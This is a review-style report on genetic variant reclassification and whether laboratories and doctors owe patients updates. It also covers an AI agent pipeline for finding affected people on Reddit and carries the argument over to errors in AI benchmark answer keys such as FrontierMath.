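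The 26 cases are the clearest evidence that revised results can fail to reach the people tested, because the laboratory had already changed its conclusion and made the new one public. If each case is a different person, they are about one in 200 of the patients in the study. The share would be higher among patients whose results had changed, which is the group that matters here. The researchers could only see what someone had written down, so they could not distinguish an unrecorded phone call from no call.

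The figure of 1.6% is a lower bound because ClinVar is incomplete. If a laboratory revises a variant without posting the change, the old class in the patient's record may still match ClinVar, so the comparison would miss the revision. The researchers found that laboratories fail to report some changes to the archive. The comparison also can't detect a label that is out of date because nobody has re-evaluated the variant. This is a large gap, since the Ontario laboratory had never re-evaluated about three-quarters of its variants.

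Fortuno and colleagues found a much larger backlog when they looked only at uncertain variants in six well-studied cancer genes. The databases of 11 Australian clinics listed 944 different variants from 1,472 patients as uncertain. ClinVar already had a well-supported answer for nearly a quarter of them. Expert panels had settled 186, and several laboratories agreed on another 45. The researchers applied current gene-specific criteria to the remaining 713 and judged 546 benign or likely benign and 20 pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

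Those judgments are a research team's proposals, and clinics would still need amended reports from the laboratories. A clinic's database can also lag behind what its staff have told the patient. Fortuno and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the 944 variants could move to the pathogenic side. People who carry those variants may be missing extra screening or preventive surgery.

### From the clinic to the patient

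The American clinic in *Characterization of variant reclassification and patient re-contact in a cancer genetics clinic* tried to contact the patient after 226 of its 232 reclassifications (97.4%). The median delay was 13 days and the longest was 589. Counselors mostly sent letters. They tried to contact the patient after all 21 changes that affected recommended care, and in 20 of those cases they both phoned and wrote.

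This is a good record, but it covers only the changes the clinic knew about, so it misses notices that never arrived from a laboratory. It also counts all attempts to reach people, including letters sent to old addresses.

Other services are less systematic. *Variant reclassification and recontact research* (Thummala, Sudhakaran and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 54 studies from the previous decade. In surveys, 89% to 95% of genetic services said they recontacted patients about reclassified results, but only 8% to 35% did so routinely, and at most 37% had a standard procedure for recontact. In a British survey, *Recontact in clinical practice*, 19 of 20 services had recontacted patients or relatives because of significant new information, but only three did so routinely. Seven had procedures, which differed between services.

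Many patients get their results from doctors outside genetics, who seem to recontact less often. *Reclassification Is All You Missed* (Ravi, Nie and colleagues, 2026) cites a national American survey in which 40% of cancer genetic counselors said they often recontacted patients, compared with 12.5% of oncologists. According to Thummala and colleagues, the survey had 634 respondents, and 71% of the oncologists said they had recontacted patients about reclassified results. But an oncologist who orders few genetic tests will see few reclassifications, and could pass on every one without recontacting patients often. It would be more useful to know what share of the reclassifications each clinician heard about and passed on.

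Oncologists were also more likely to support a routine system for recontacting people than the genetic professionals who would probably have to run it. In the studies that Thummala and colleagues reviewed, 78.6% of oncologists supported one, compared with 20% to 69.7% of genetic professionals, depending on the survey. Genetic counselors already do most of the recontacting. Their field's objections include a lack of time and staff, out-of-date contact details, and the fear that a clinic could face a negligence claim if it promised to recontact people and then failed to do so.

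People also disagree about who should start a re-evaluation. Patients and doctors outside genetics would prefer the referring doctor or a specialist to do it, while genetics professionals would prefer the laboratory to. American professional guidance describes the task as a shared responsibility, which Stergachis says has made it "no one's responsibility". *Attitudes toward uncertain results from prenatal exome sequencing* reports a national survey of prenatal care professionals in which only 21.4% said they would recontact patients if an uncertain variant changed class many years after the test.

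Online patient portals can reduce the work of notifying patients. *Electronic Patient Portals as a Modality for Returning Reclassified Genetic Test Results* (Makhnoon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied 801 patients with reclassified cancer-gene variants at a medical centre in Dallas. Staff notified 302 of them through the portal, nearly always about changes that didn't affect their care. Of those, 244 (about 80%) opened the message, after a median of 3.6 hours. Patients sent the clinic about as many portal messages in the month after a reclassification as in the month before, though the researchers had no data on phone calls.

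However, 250 of the 801 patients (31%) had no active portal account when their variant changed class. Hispanic patients were less likely than others to have one, and Makhnoon and colleagues list the lack of a Spanish-language portal among the known barriers. A clinic that relied on portal messages alone would miss many people. The logs also record only whether someone opened a message, not whether they understood it.

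### How patients respond

Most patients in these studies want to hear about any change. In the interview studies that Thummala and colleagues reviewed, 89% of patients supported recontact for all reclassifications. Only 45% of laboratory directors in a separate survey agreed. Gupta, Park and colleagues interviewed 20 people with reclassified results for *Not Forgotten* (2026) and found that they generally wanted to know whichever way the result had changed. Many saw the news as a sign that their care was continuing. They found even changes from uncertain to benign meaningful, although these are the changes that laboratories and clinics most readily leave out.

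All 20 had already received a reclassified result. The study therefore leaves out people clinics had lost touch with, who might feel differently about the system.

Even people who want to hear about a revised result can find the news hard to receive. *Recontacting patients in clinical genetics services* describes British patients who benefited from being told but still found the experience psychologically complicated. Thummala and colleagues concluded that good and bad emotional outcomes didn't depend on the type of reclassification, but Gupta and colleagues found that its direction did influence how people felt. An Australian interview study, *Exploring the impact of the reclassification of a hereditary cancer syndrome gene*, recommends a face-to-face appointment and at least one follow-up after a downgrade, because some patients react badly. Only 29% of those invited to the study took part,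 and people with downgraded results were especially hard to recruit.

Patients' memory of revised results is a more consistent problem. Halverson, Connors and colleagues (2020), in *Patient perspectives on variant reclassification after cancer susceptibility testing*, interviewed 20 patients of a Nashville cancer clinic, which had told them all about a reclassification an average of four years earlier. They all remembered their original result, but many remembered little or nothing about the revision. Three, all of whom had been told by letter, insisted that their result had never changed. One woman, whose result had gone from likely pathogenic to pathogenic, compared the update to renaming "Gobbledygook" as "Gobbledygook Part B". Her indifference was reasonable, since that change rarely affects care. But six participants whose changes could have affected their care also showed little interest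 in the new result or little understanding of it.

One of the 20 had undergone irreversible treatment because of a result that the laboratory later downgraded. She had breast cancer and a TP53 gene variant that the laboratory had called likely pathogenic. That pointed to Li-Fraumeni syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of many cancers. Her surgeons recommended removing both breasts, and she agreed. The following year, the clinic told her that the variant was now classified as uncertain and that it no longer recommended preventive surgery. She and her husband "were pretty angry". Two years after the operation, she told the interviewer that she had become more cautious but hadn't lost trust, and that she respected the laboratory for rechecking its work.

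Her reaction was fairly typical, as only three of the 20 said the reclassification had reduced their confidence in medical genetics. These interviews can't show how often people have surgery because of a label that later changes, because Halverson and colleagues sought out patients whose reclassifications could matter clinically, and about half of those eligible took part.

Upgrades can lead to rapid changes in care. *A multicenter study of clinical impact of variant of uncertain significance reclassification* followed up 27 patients whose uncertain variants became pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Twelve of them began more intensive screening or had preventive surgery. One, who had a BRCA2 variant, had her breasts and ovaries removed. Another eight had already taken the appropriate measures before the upgrade. Two had died before it came. (For the other five, the researchers had too little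 follow-up or no clinical data.)

For relatives, the evidence is thinner and consists mostly of individual cases. Chris Evert received a call because a laboratory had reclassified her late sister's variant. One of the women whom Halverson and colleagues interviewed was about to have a preventive double mastectomy because of a "pathogenic" BRCA2 variant when a different laboratory tested her niece and classified the same variant as uncertain. The woman called her clinic and discovered that her own laboratory had also downgraded the variant, without telling the clinic. She believed that both of them would have had unnecessary surgery if her niece had used the same laboratory as she did.

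Clinics sometimes learn about revisions the same way. Three of the Australian clinic representatives said they found out when a relative of an earlier patient was referred to them. Finding out this way helps only families in which another relative happens to seek a test.

### Automated notices and patient registries

Software can ensure that a laboratory sends out notices of revised results. *A systematic approach to the reporting of medically relevant findings* describes such a system in the MedSeq Project, a study of whole-genome sequencing. A change in the laboratory's database triggered an email to the patient's physician with a link to the updated report. The third phase of eMERGE, an American research programme that links genetic data to medical records, used automatic notices on a larger scale. Clinical sites working with one of its sequencing centres received a notice as soon as a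 reported variant changed class.

*Reanalysis of eMERGE phase III sequence variants in 10,500 participants* (2022) reports that the laboratory reanalysed 1,855 variants and reclassified 45, which affected 67 participants. Of the 45 changes, 27 were upgrades from uncertain to pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and eight were downgrades from those classes to uncertain. Automation therefore handled the step at which the Australian laboratories and clinics disagreed. But the figure of 67 includes everyone whose results changed, whether or not they were told, and each site still had to find its own participants and explain the news. Automatic delivery also doesn't help with variants that nobody has re-evaluated.

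Other systems send updates directly to patients. GenomeConnect is a patient registry run by ClinGen, one of the bodies that write the classification standards. *Recontacting registry participants with genetic updates through GenomeConnect, the ClinGen patient registry* (Savatt, Azzariti and colleagues, 2021) describes how it updates participants about their variants and about newly discovered links between genes and diseases. A registry can still reach people who have changed doctors, but only if they joined it. Those who join are probably more engaged than average, so their responses may be a poor guide to how other patients would react.

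MyCancerGene, an online portal for people with cancer-gene results, messaged patients automatically, but only after several manual steps. According to *Developing the MyCancerGene Digital Health Portal to Improve Patients’ Understanding*, the laboratory first had to notify the genetics provider, who then contacted the research team. Together they rewrote three sections of the patient's page, and programmers added the new text. The system then sent the patient a message. If the laboratory never sent the first notice, the portal could not alert the patient.

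None of these projects randomly assigned patients to its system or to ordinary care. *The Genetics Update* is a protocol for a randomised trial of a digital platform that delivers updated genomic results. A trial of this kind could show whether such a platform works better than the alternative.

### Searching for patients online

All these systems work only if someone has the patient's details. Ravi and colleagues tried to find people through their public posts instead. Their system, PRISM, is a series of AI agents built on a language model. The first agent looks for posts in which someone describes an earlier genetic result that may since have changed. The next extracts the gene, the variant and the test date. Ordinary software looks up the variant's past and present classes in ClinVar. If the two differ, another agent drafts a message describing the change and referring the person to a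 genetic counselor. The researchers ran PRISM on posts from 32 health communities on Reddit but did not contact anyone.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts screened | 3,900,607 |
| Posts that appeared to describe a result worth rechecking | 11,253 |
| Posts with a variant that PRISM could match to a ClinVar classification | 399 |
| Candidate changes | 123 |
| Candidates that changed or first appeared in ClinVar after the test date | 45 |

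The last row comes from a later check against archived copies of ClinVar. PRISM had compared a single laboratory's past classification with ClinVar's current overall classification. If laboratories already disagreed at the time of the test, this comparison could make an old disagreement look like a change. Of the 123 candidates, 112 were supposed moves to "conflicting", ClinVar's status for variants on which laboratories disagree, and 74 of those hadn't changed. Only five candidates were moves from uncertain to pathogenic or likely pathogenic, the kind most likely to affect someone's care.

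A clinician then reviewed 30 of the drafts. The reclassification was stated correctly in 27, but only 15 were fit to send. The 12 drafts that were accurate but unsuitable had problems such as inconsistent advice about whom to see, needless repetition, and statements about what a doctor might do. Three of the 30 reported that an uncertain variant had been reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and only one of those was fit to send.

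Some of the 27 drafts judged accurate may also be wrong, because the clinician checked them against the classifications PRISM had retrieved, not the archived copies of ClinVar. Of the 30 drafts, 24 concerned moves to "conflicting", and about two-thirds of such moves in the full set weren't real changes. If the sample was typical, around 16 of the drafts described a change that never happened.

The researchers also tested whether an AI model could take over the clinician's review. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the same 30 drafts, and its ratings matched the clinician's no better than chance. One clinician's opinion is a limited standard, but the result does not support sending messages without human review.

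The dry run can't show how many relevant posts PRISM missed. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of posts by hand, and about 84% of those that PRISM had flagged were relevant. Measuring how many it missed would require a random sample, but relevant posts are so rare that 1,000 random posts would contain only about three. PRISM also can't reach people who never post about their results.

It is also unclear whether people would welcome the messages. Someone who asks strangers on Reddit about a test result hasn't agreed to let a hospital's software look up that result. Ravi and colleagues are surveying patients, caregivers and clinicians about such outreach. They propose that a hospital, laboratory or registry run PRISM, with a clinician checking each case. Screening all 3.9 million posts cost about $700 in model fees, so the clinician's time would probably be the main expense.

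## Professional statements and law on the duty to recontact

As of October 2025, no law explicitly required laboratories to re-evaluate old genetic results routinely, and no court had held anyone liable for failing to tell a patient about a reclassification (Sentell and Zawati, 2025, *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation*). Professional bodies ask for more than the law requires, but their wording usually lets the laboratory or the doctor decide.

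People who argue about a "duty to recontact" often mean different things by it. The phrase can cover five tasks: re-evaluating old labels on a schedule, re-evaluating a label when somebody asks, publishing a change, notifying the clinician who ordered the test, and notifying the patient. Someone could accept any of these as a duty without accepting the others.

### What the professional bodies ask

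The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) issued two statements in 2019. *Patient re-contact after revision of genomic test results* (David, Best and colleagues, 2019) covers recontact, and a companion statement covers re-evaluation inside the laboratory. In the same year, the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG, 2019) advised researchers who had already returned results to participants. *EMQN best practice guidelines for genetic testing* (McDevitt, Durkie and colleagues, 2024) is for European laboratories that test for inherited breast and ovarian cancer. *Canadian College of Medical Geneticists* (Goh, 2024) summarises that college's advice on recontact. The most recent ACMG statement is *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026).

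All of this is guidance, and ACMG says that following its statements is voluntary. McDevitt and colleagues use "must" for recommendations they consider essential and "should" for those they strongly advise but accept may not suit every laboratory.

| Task | Who would do it | Firmest wording for clinical tests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluate on a schedule | Laboratory | "Must consider" a review after a set period, but only if something else prompts it | McDevitt and colleagues |
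| Re-evaluate on request | Laboratory | "Must consider" a review when the referring consultant asks, after the same period | McDevitt and colleagues |
| Publish the change | Laboratory | "Critical" to share classifications | Mighton and colleagues |
| Notify the clinician | Laboratory | Responsibility "rests with the clinical laboratory" | David and colleagues |
| Notify the patient | Ordering clinician | "Should make reasonable efforts" | David and colleagues |

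Scheduled re-evaluation has the least support. Under the European guideline, a laboratory chooses a period, such as 12 months. After that period, it must consider a review if it finds the variant again, new information appears elsewhere, new clinical details about the patient or family arrive, or the referring consultant asks. The laboratory is required only to consider a review, and the passage of time alone does not trigger that requirement.

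ACMG's other 2019 statement recommends that laboratories have protocols for re-evaluating variants and for reanalysing whole cases. According to Sentell and Zawati, it neither requires routine re-evaluation nor specifies whether the laboratory or the clinician should start it. ASHG, by contrast, tells researchers that they have no responsibility to search the literature for changes, as Roberts and Foulkes (2020) point out in *Genetic Duties*.

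Re-evaluation on request is less controversial. The Canadian college describes a "push and pull" arrangement, in which clinicians request updates (pull) when a patient's condition changes or enough time has passed, and laboratories report significant changes they have made themselves (push). McDevitt and colleagues offer sample wording for uncertain results, inviting the clinician to request a review before making any new decision based on the variant. David and colleagues suggest that patients ask for an update when planning a pregnancy, during a pregnancy, or after a sudden death or serious diagnosis in the family.

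This only works if patients know that results can change. David and colleagues want doctors to explain this before taking the sample and again when giving the result. They acknowledge that patients may not recognise when to ask, and that language, literacy and unfamiliarity with the medical system make this harder. Even so, they advise doctors to tell patients, in conversation and in writing, that nobody can promise recontact unless the patient initiates it.

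Mighton and colleagues tell laboratories to publish even the variants they leave out of patients' reports, and the European guideline says laboratories should submit variants to a database such as ClinVar. Mighton and colleagues note that 78% of the more than 4 million different variants in ClinVar have been classified by only one laboratory, which suggests that most have been seen in only one person. Other laboratories have no classification to compare for those variants. But publication doesn't replace notification. The laboratories of the 26 patients in *Imprecision medicine* had posted a new class in ClinVar, but nobody had told the patients.

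David and colleagues gave the clearest wording on notifying clinicians in 2019, when they placed that responsibility on the laboratory. Seven years later, Mighton and colleagues wrote only that laboratories "are encouraged" to update reports. The wording may differ because ACMG's committee on social, ethical and legal issues produced the earlier statement and its laboratory quality committee produced the later one. Sentell and Zawati saw a similar mismatch between the two statements from 2019.

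Mighton and colleagues also suggest an order of priority for laboratories that can't update every report. Changes from a definite class to uncertain, or to the opposite class, come first because they are unexpected. Changes from uncertain to a definite class come next, and changes within the pathogenic or benign side, such as likely pathogenic to pathogenic, come last. This order depends more on how surprising a change is than on how it could affect the patient. An upgrade from uncertain to pathogenic, as in the Evert family's case, gets the same priority as a downgrade from uncertain to benign, although the upgrade may call for surgery. Under the European guideline, laboratories should instead notify clinicians and other laboratories when a change is likely to alter care.

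Responsibility for telling the patient has moved over time. *Recontacting patients in clinical genetics services* reports that ACMG's first statement on the subject, in 1999, gave the main role to the primary care doctor, who would ask about new illnesses in the family and watch for relevant developments. David and colleagues ask the doctor who ordered the test to make reasonable efforts to tell the patient once the laboratory has been in touch. The Canadian college expects the same of clinicians.

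ASHG provides a decision tree for whether to recontact research participants. Researchers check, among other things, whether the ethics approval is still open, whether they can still link the data to names, whether the variant has moved into or out of the pathogenic classes, and whether the project still has funding. The answers lead to one of four conclusions: there is no responsibility to recontact, recontact is desirable if resources allow, recontact is advised, or recontact is strongly recommended. In an ASHG interview about the statement, the bioethicist Yvonne Bombard added that the responsibility is stronger when participants were told to expect contact and when the new interpretation is highly certain.

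### Wrong at the time, or changed later

American law is stricter about medical advice that was wrong when given than about reasonable advice that later evidence overturned. Marchant, Barnes and colleagues (2020), in *From Genetics to Genomics*, write that health care providers have always had a duty to try to reach past patients when they discover, or should have discovered, that their original advice was wrong at the time. If the advice was sound at the time, courts have recognised a duty to recontact in only two limited circumstances, one of which is when a doctor has performed a procedure that requires established follow-up. Marchant and colleagues add that the distinction is hard to apply in genetics, because experts can disagree about the same variant at the same time.

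The best-known lawsuit, *Williams v. Quest Diagnostics*, concerns an alleged error in the original classification of a variant. According to Roberts and Foulkes, Christian Williams began having seizures in his first year. The laboratory reported his variant in the gene SCN1A as uncertain, and his doctors ruled out Dravet syndrome, a severe seizure disorder. He received drugs that make seizures worse in people with that syndrome, and he died in 2008, before his third birthday. His mother later found studies, done before the test, that linked the variant to Dravet syndrome, including one by the laboratory's director, and she sued in 2016.

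According to Sentell and Zawati, the court ruled for the laboratory because there was too little evidence that the alleged misclassification had caused the death. They present the case as an example of courts declining to impose a duty. But the mother complained that the laboratory should have classified the variant correctly in the first place, so the ruling is weak evidence on whether the laboratory would have had to revisit a label that was reasonable when issued. Because the court ruled on causation, it also did not settle whether an original misclassification could lead to liability in another case.

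### What a patient would have to prove

A patient who sued over a missed update would need to show that the laboratory or doctor owed a duty, failed to meet it, and caused an injury as a result. Roberts and Foulkes illustrate the difficulty with an invented patient, based on a real reclassification. She receives an uncertain BRCA1 result in 2010. The laboratory upgrades the variant to pathogenic in 2015, but nobody tells her, and in 2020, at 37, she has stage 4 breast cancer. Her claim would depend partly on whether she would have had preventive surgery, and whether earlier screening would have saved her or only given her another year. Some American states allow compensation for a lost chance of survival, which makes such a claim easier. If she had stayed healthy, she would probably have no claim.

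It is also unclear which rules apply to laboratories. Roberts and Foulkes surveyed all 50 states to see whether a clinical laboratory counts as a health care provider under malpractice law. It does by statute in six states and by court decision in 15, but courts in four have decided the opposite, and 25 have no clear answer. Being classed as a provider can help a laboratory as well as burden it, since malpractice law often has shorter deadlines for suing and caps on damages. In *Williams*, the laboratory argued that it was a health care provider, because the claim would then have been too late.

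For doctors, the main uncertainty is how long the duty lasts. A doctor's special obligations usually end with treatment, and a geneticist may see a patient only once or twice. Roberts and Foulkes argue that news from the laboratory could revive the obligation. They cite *Cox v. Paul*, in which the Indiana Supreme Court held that a cursory search of patient records, with no further effort, did not satisfy a duty to warn patients about a recalled treatment. A court might treat a reclassification the same way, but none has done so yet.

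In *Reclassification of Genetic Test Results*, Clayton summarises a 2021 article she wrote with colleagues on whether the law requires reinterpretation. She considers requested reviews fairly straightforward because the laboratory knows where to send the answer and a doctor is waiting for it. Problems arise when a laboratory reclassifies a variant on its own initiative. The doctor who ordered the test may have moved to another practice or may never open the new report, and the patient's current doctor may not know about the test. In *Williams*, some of the doctors said they hadn't known about it. Clayton warns that an unread report in the medical record could expose the clinicians and institutions that received it to liability.

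### How Roberts and Foulkes would divide the duty

Roberts and Foulkes want courts to recognise two new duties. The laboratory would have to reinterpret a patient's result after a variant is reclassified and inform the doctor who ordered the test, and that doctor would have to tell the patient. They draw on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that liability should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. Laboratories know when a variant's classification has changed but often lack patients' addresses. Doctors have, or once had, a way to reach the patient, but rarely follow the literature on individual variants.

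To decide whether someone had broken one of these duties, Roberts and Foulkes suggest a formula associated with the judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is unreasonable if

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Roberts and Foulkes expect different answers for different defendants. A small cancer laboratory that works regularly with a few doctors might have to do more than a large laboratory that serves thousands, for which an email to the ordering doctor could be enough. A rural family doctor has fewer resources than a geneticist at a major hospital, but may know every patient and need only phone them. Roberts and Foulkes acknowledge that juries rarely have actual numbers to put into the formula, so it is more a way of thinking than a calculation.

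The formula does help to separate scheduled re-evaluation from notification. In the two cohorts of more than a million people each, laboratories upgraded between 0.7% and 1.5% of uncertain variants to pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Reviewing a random uncertain variant therefore has a small chance of finding an upgrade, even allowing for the many variants that nobody had re-evaluated. Once a laboratory has found an upgrade, it no longer faces that uncertainty, and passing on the news is a modest burden. A court could reasonably require notification without requiring scheduled re-evaluation.

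### The case for a duty

Supporters of a duty argue that the laboratory stores the data, classifies the variant and is the first to know when the classification changes. Patients don't follow research on individual variants and have no reason to ask about a result they think is final. Roberts and Foulkes add that leaving patients to ask for updates would be hardest on people who struggle with English or medical instructions. About a third of American adults have difficulty with tasks such as following the directions on a prescription label. People without European ancestry also receive more uncertain results, so they have more to lose if nobody updates those results.

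Supporters also point out that, unlike most other medical test results, such as a blood pressure reading, a DNA sequence from 2010 is still accurate for the patient today, and a laboratory can reinterpret it without a new sample. Roberts and Foulkes describe an argument by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and other ethicists and clinicians that, for this reason, ordering and performing a genetic test creates an ethical duty to reinterpret it. The benefit can be large. Sentell and Zawati cite studies in which systematic reanalysis found a diagnosis for a further 13% to 22% of unsolved cases, but those figures are for re-examining a patient's whole case, which takes more work than checking one variant.

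An outdated label can cause grave harm. Roberts and Foulkes describe seven members of one family who had their ovaries and fallopian tubes removed in 2016 and 2017 after a test found a BRCA variant. Two also had double mastectomies. In 2019, a genetic counselor told them that the laboratory now considered the variant uncertain. Roberts and Foulkes use the case to show why patients need accurate, timely information. But the laboratory reclassified the variant after the operations, so a duty to report changes would not have prevented them. An earlier re-evaluation might have, if there was already enough evidence to reclassify the variant. The invented BRCA1 patient is a better argument for notification, because the laboratory had the answer five years before her diagnosis.

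### Objections and replies

The strongest practical objection is the open-ended cost. Each new test adds to the labels a laboratory might have to monitor indefinitely, often with no way to charge for the work. Sentell and Zawati set out the ethical objection that a clinician's continuing duty of care doesn't extend to routinely reassessing every uncertain variant, and that nobody offered the original test on that condition. Those who hold this view would make exceptions for uncertain variants that someone has flagged as potentially important and for cases where the laboratory is paid for reinterpretation. They would also have laboratories concentrate on pathogenic labels, especially those at high risk of being false positives.

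Supporters reply that software is making reviews cheaper and that laboratories can prioritise the changes most likely to affect care. Roberts and Foulkes concede that a laboratory still has to monitor all its uncertain variants to find the few that become pathogenic. One re-evaluation can serve everyone who carries the same variant, spreading the cost. But if most variants in ClinVar have been seen in only one person, as Mighton and colleagues believe, this saving applies mainly to the more common variants, which are also the most likely to be harmless. Cost is therefore a good argument against requiring frequent reviews of every variant, but a poor reason not to report a change the laboratory has already made.

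In a survey that Sentell and Zawati cite, 59% of clinicians but only 39% of laboratory directors thought laboratories should start the reinterpretation. Yet 74% of laboratory professionals said a laboratory's responsibility for reinterpreting the variants it had reported should have no fixed end.

Clinics may also be unable to find former patients who have moved, changed their names or switched doctors. Supporters answer that the law would require only reasonable efforts. Phone calls, certified letters and contact with relatives could count, and a doctor who kept a record of them would have a defence even if they failed. David and colleagues make patients responsible for keeping their contact details up to date. Roberts and Foulkes accept this in general but doubt that it is fair to someone who saw a geneticist once, years ago. The difficulty of finding patients also gives a laboratory no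 reason to withhold a notice from the doctor who ordered the test.

Some patients may not want to know. David and colleagues say patients have a right to decline recontact, and ASHG gives research participants the right to decline a reinterpretation. Roberts and Foulkes suggest the doctor could first ask whether the patient wants the updated result. But asking tells the patient that something has changed, which may be hard to ignore after years with an uncertain BRCA result. Asking before the test avoids that problem, although someone who is healthy at 30 may feel differently later, after a sister's diagnosis. In the survey cited by Sentell and Zawati, patients and doctors outside genetics favoured explicit consent before any reinterpretation, while most genetics professionals thought it unnecessary.

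The possibility that a new label might itself change is a reason to explain to the patient how firm the new class is, but a weak reason to leave them with the old class, which the laboratory has already rejected. Telling the patient could still cause alarm and then require a second correction. Bombard's point about certainty partly addresses this risk, since ASHG makes the responsibility to recontact stronger when researchers are confident in the new interpretation. McDevitt and colleagues require every reissued report to state that it replaces the earlier one, so the next doctor can at least see which result is current.

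The last objection is that liability could discourage testing. Sentell and Zawati report that many laboratories already prefer narrow tests of well-understood genes, partly to limit future liability for findings they didn't report. A duty to recontact could add to that pressure, and patients with unusual conditions would lose most. Roberts and Foulkes respond that courts should proceed case by case and consider a defendant's resources. They also urge laboratories and doctors to explain their policies in terms of service and consent forms, but worry that laboratories could use those terms to waive their liability, leaving patients with no remedy.

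A badly designed duty to recontact could also discourage re-evaluation. Sentell and Zawati describe a 2016 European guideline under which laboratories need not look for reclassifications, but if they make one, they must reanalyse the data, issue a report and contact clinicians. A laboratory that follows the literature closely would take on a great deal of work, which it could avoid by never looking. A rule meant to get laboratories to find outdated labels would have to combine the duty to notify with payment for re-evaluation, or with at least a minimal duty to re-evaluate.

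### Publishers of benchmarks and datasets

The professional statements and court cases all concern people who took genetic tests or received medical care, so there is only argument, not evidence, about whether any of these reasons apply to a company or university that publishes AI benchmarks or training data.

The argument from knowledge applies best when the answer key is private. Epoch AI keeps the FrontierMath problems unpublished, so outsiders can't check most of them. This puts it in much the same position as a laboratory that holds a patient's data. Anyone can look for mistakes in a public benchmark, as Land and Bikel did. Its publisher still controls the official copy and is the natural recipient of error reports, but has no special access to the evidence.

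Some users may not know to ask. An AI developer who runs a benchmark can check for a new version, but a hospital manager who chose a model partly because of its score may never have heard of the answer key. That manager is more like the patient who thinks the result is final.

The argument from grave harm is usually weaker for AI. A wrong answer in a set of maths problems may distort a ranking, but it won't lead directly to surgery. The argument is stronger for labelled skin photographs that companies use to train diagnostic software, because one mislabelled group of melanomas could affect many patients. The Hand formula implies that publishers should take more care when they know people rely on their labels for serious decisions.

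Dataset publishers don't have the personal obligation that a doctor has to a patient. The publisher of a free dataset usually has no relationship with the people who download it, and is even further removed from those who use the resulting models. There is also no equivalent of the ordering doctor, who knows both the test and the patient. That makes it hard to justify a duty to notify every affected person. A duty to publish corrections and consider reported errors requires much less, and doesn't depend on such a relationship.

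The objections also change in strength. A dataset's users are harder to find than a clinic's patients, but one public correction can reach many users at once. The burden is easier to limit for a benchmark with a few hundred items than for a laboratory with hundreds of thousands of variants. A university team whose grant has ended, though, could fairly point to ASHG's view that the responsibility is weaker without funding. A developer's wish to keep an inflated score is not comparable to a patient's interest in not knowing about a disease.

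The worry about discouraging re-evaluation applies to AI benchmarks almost unchanged. If the only duty were to disclose known mistakes, a publisher who audited an answer key might have to announce that a third of it was faulty, while a rival who never checked could go on advertising a benchmark with no known errors. The careful publisher would bear all the expense and embarrassment.

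## Audits of AI benchmarks and what corrected answers do to scores

Audits published in 2026 found errors in 42% of the problems in one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks, and major faults in about a quarter of the tasks in a collection of 168 benchmarks. Scores rose when people repaired or removed the faulty items, but model rankings mostly stayed the same in the two largest repairs. The effect on rankings depends on how many answers in the key are wrong and whether some models match those wrong answers more often than others.

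### How wrong keys change a score

Suppose a share r of a benchmark's keys is wrong. A model answers a share a of the sound items correctly, and matches a wrong key with probability w. Its score is then

measured score = (1 − r)a + rw

If a fifth of the keys are wrong (r = 0.2), the better of two models can rank lower:

| | Accuracy on sound items (a) | Chance of matching a wrong key (w) | Measured score |
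|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.730 |
| Model B | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.748 |

With these values of a and w, model B overtakes model A once about 14% of the keys are wrong. The wrong keys also misrepresent where model A fails. Model A loses 27 points, 19 of them on items with a wrong key, so anyone studying its failures would mostly be looking at errors in the benchmark.

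If w is the same for every model, the order can't change, and each gap between models shrinks to (1 − r) times its true size. Maths problems with long numerical answers come close to this case, because a model is unlikely to give a particular wrong number by accident.

The order of the models also holds on many tests with two options. A model that usually picks the better option matches a wrong key only when it makes a mistake, so w is about 1 − a. The score becomes r + (1 − 2r)a, which still rises with a as long as fewer than half the keys are wrong. But the gaps between models shrink faster. With a fifth of the keys wrong, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to a measured lead of 6.

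Models can change places in the ranking only if w differs between them for some other reason. One model may have trained on the same faulty labels, or it may share a misconception with the people who wrote the key. In the audit by Land and Bikel, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 matched labels flagged as wrong at a rate 40 percentage points higher than its peers did. If a tenth of a benchmark's keys were wrong in that way, this difference would raise the model's score by 4 points relative to its peers.

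Repairing the faulty items replaces w with a′, the model's accuracy on the repaired versions, so the score changes by r(a′ − w). The score rises if the model solves the repaired items more often than it matched the old keys.

### FrontierMath, version 2

Epoch AI released the second version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). It corrected 123 and removed 5 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest tier.

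Earlier estimates of the error rate were much lower.

| Date | Estimated share of faulty problems | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About 5% | Second reviews of a random subsample |
| October 2025 | 7% at release, 2% known and still uncorrected | Epoch AI's running count |
| May 2026 | About a third, with "fatal" errors | AI-assisted review, before human checks were complete |
| June 2026 | 42% | Problems corrected or removed |

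The known error rate rose from 2% to 42% in eight months, mainly because someone checked for errors. The Ontario genetics laboratory's reclassification rate likewise depended on how many variants staff had re-evaluated.

The 2024 estimate is harder to explain. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, based it on a random subsample, so the choice of problems shouldn't have biased it. But the second reviewers probably missed most of the errors. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution can easily miss a mistake in it.

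At least one published conclusion relied on the low estimates. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI pooled more than a hundred runs and found that models had solved 165 of 290 problems (57%) at least once. It guessed that further runs would raise this to 70% at most. It attributed 10 percentage points of the remaining 30% to faulty problems, a deliberately high estimate, and concluded that models at the time probably could not solve about 20% of the benchmark.

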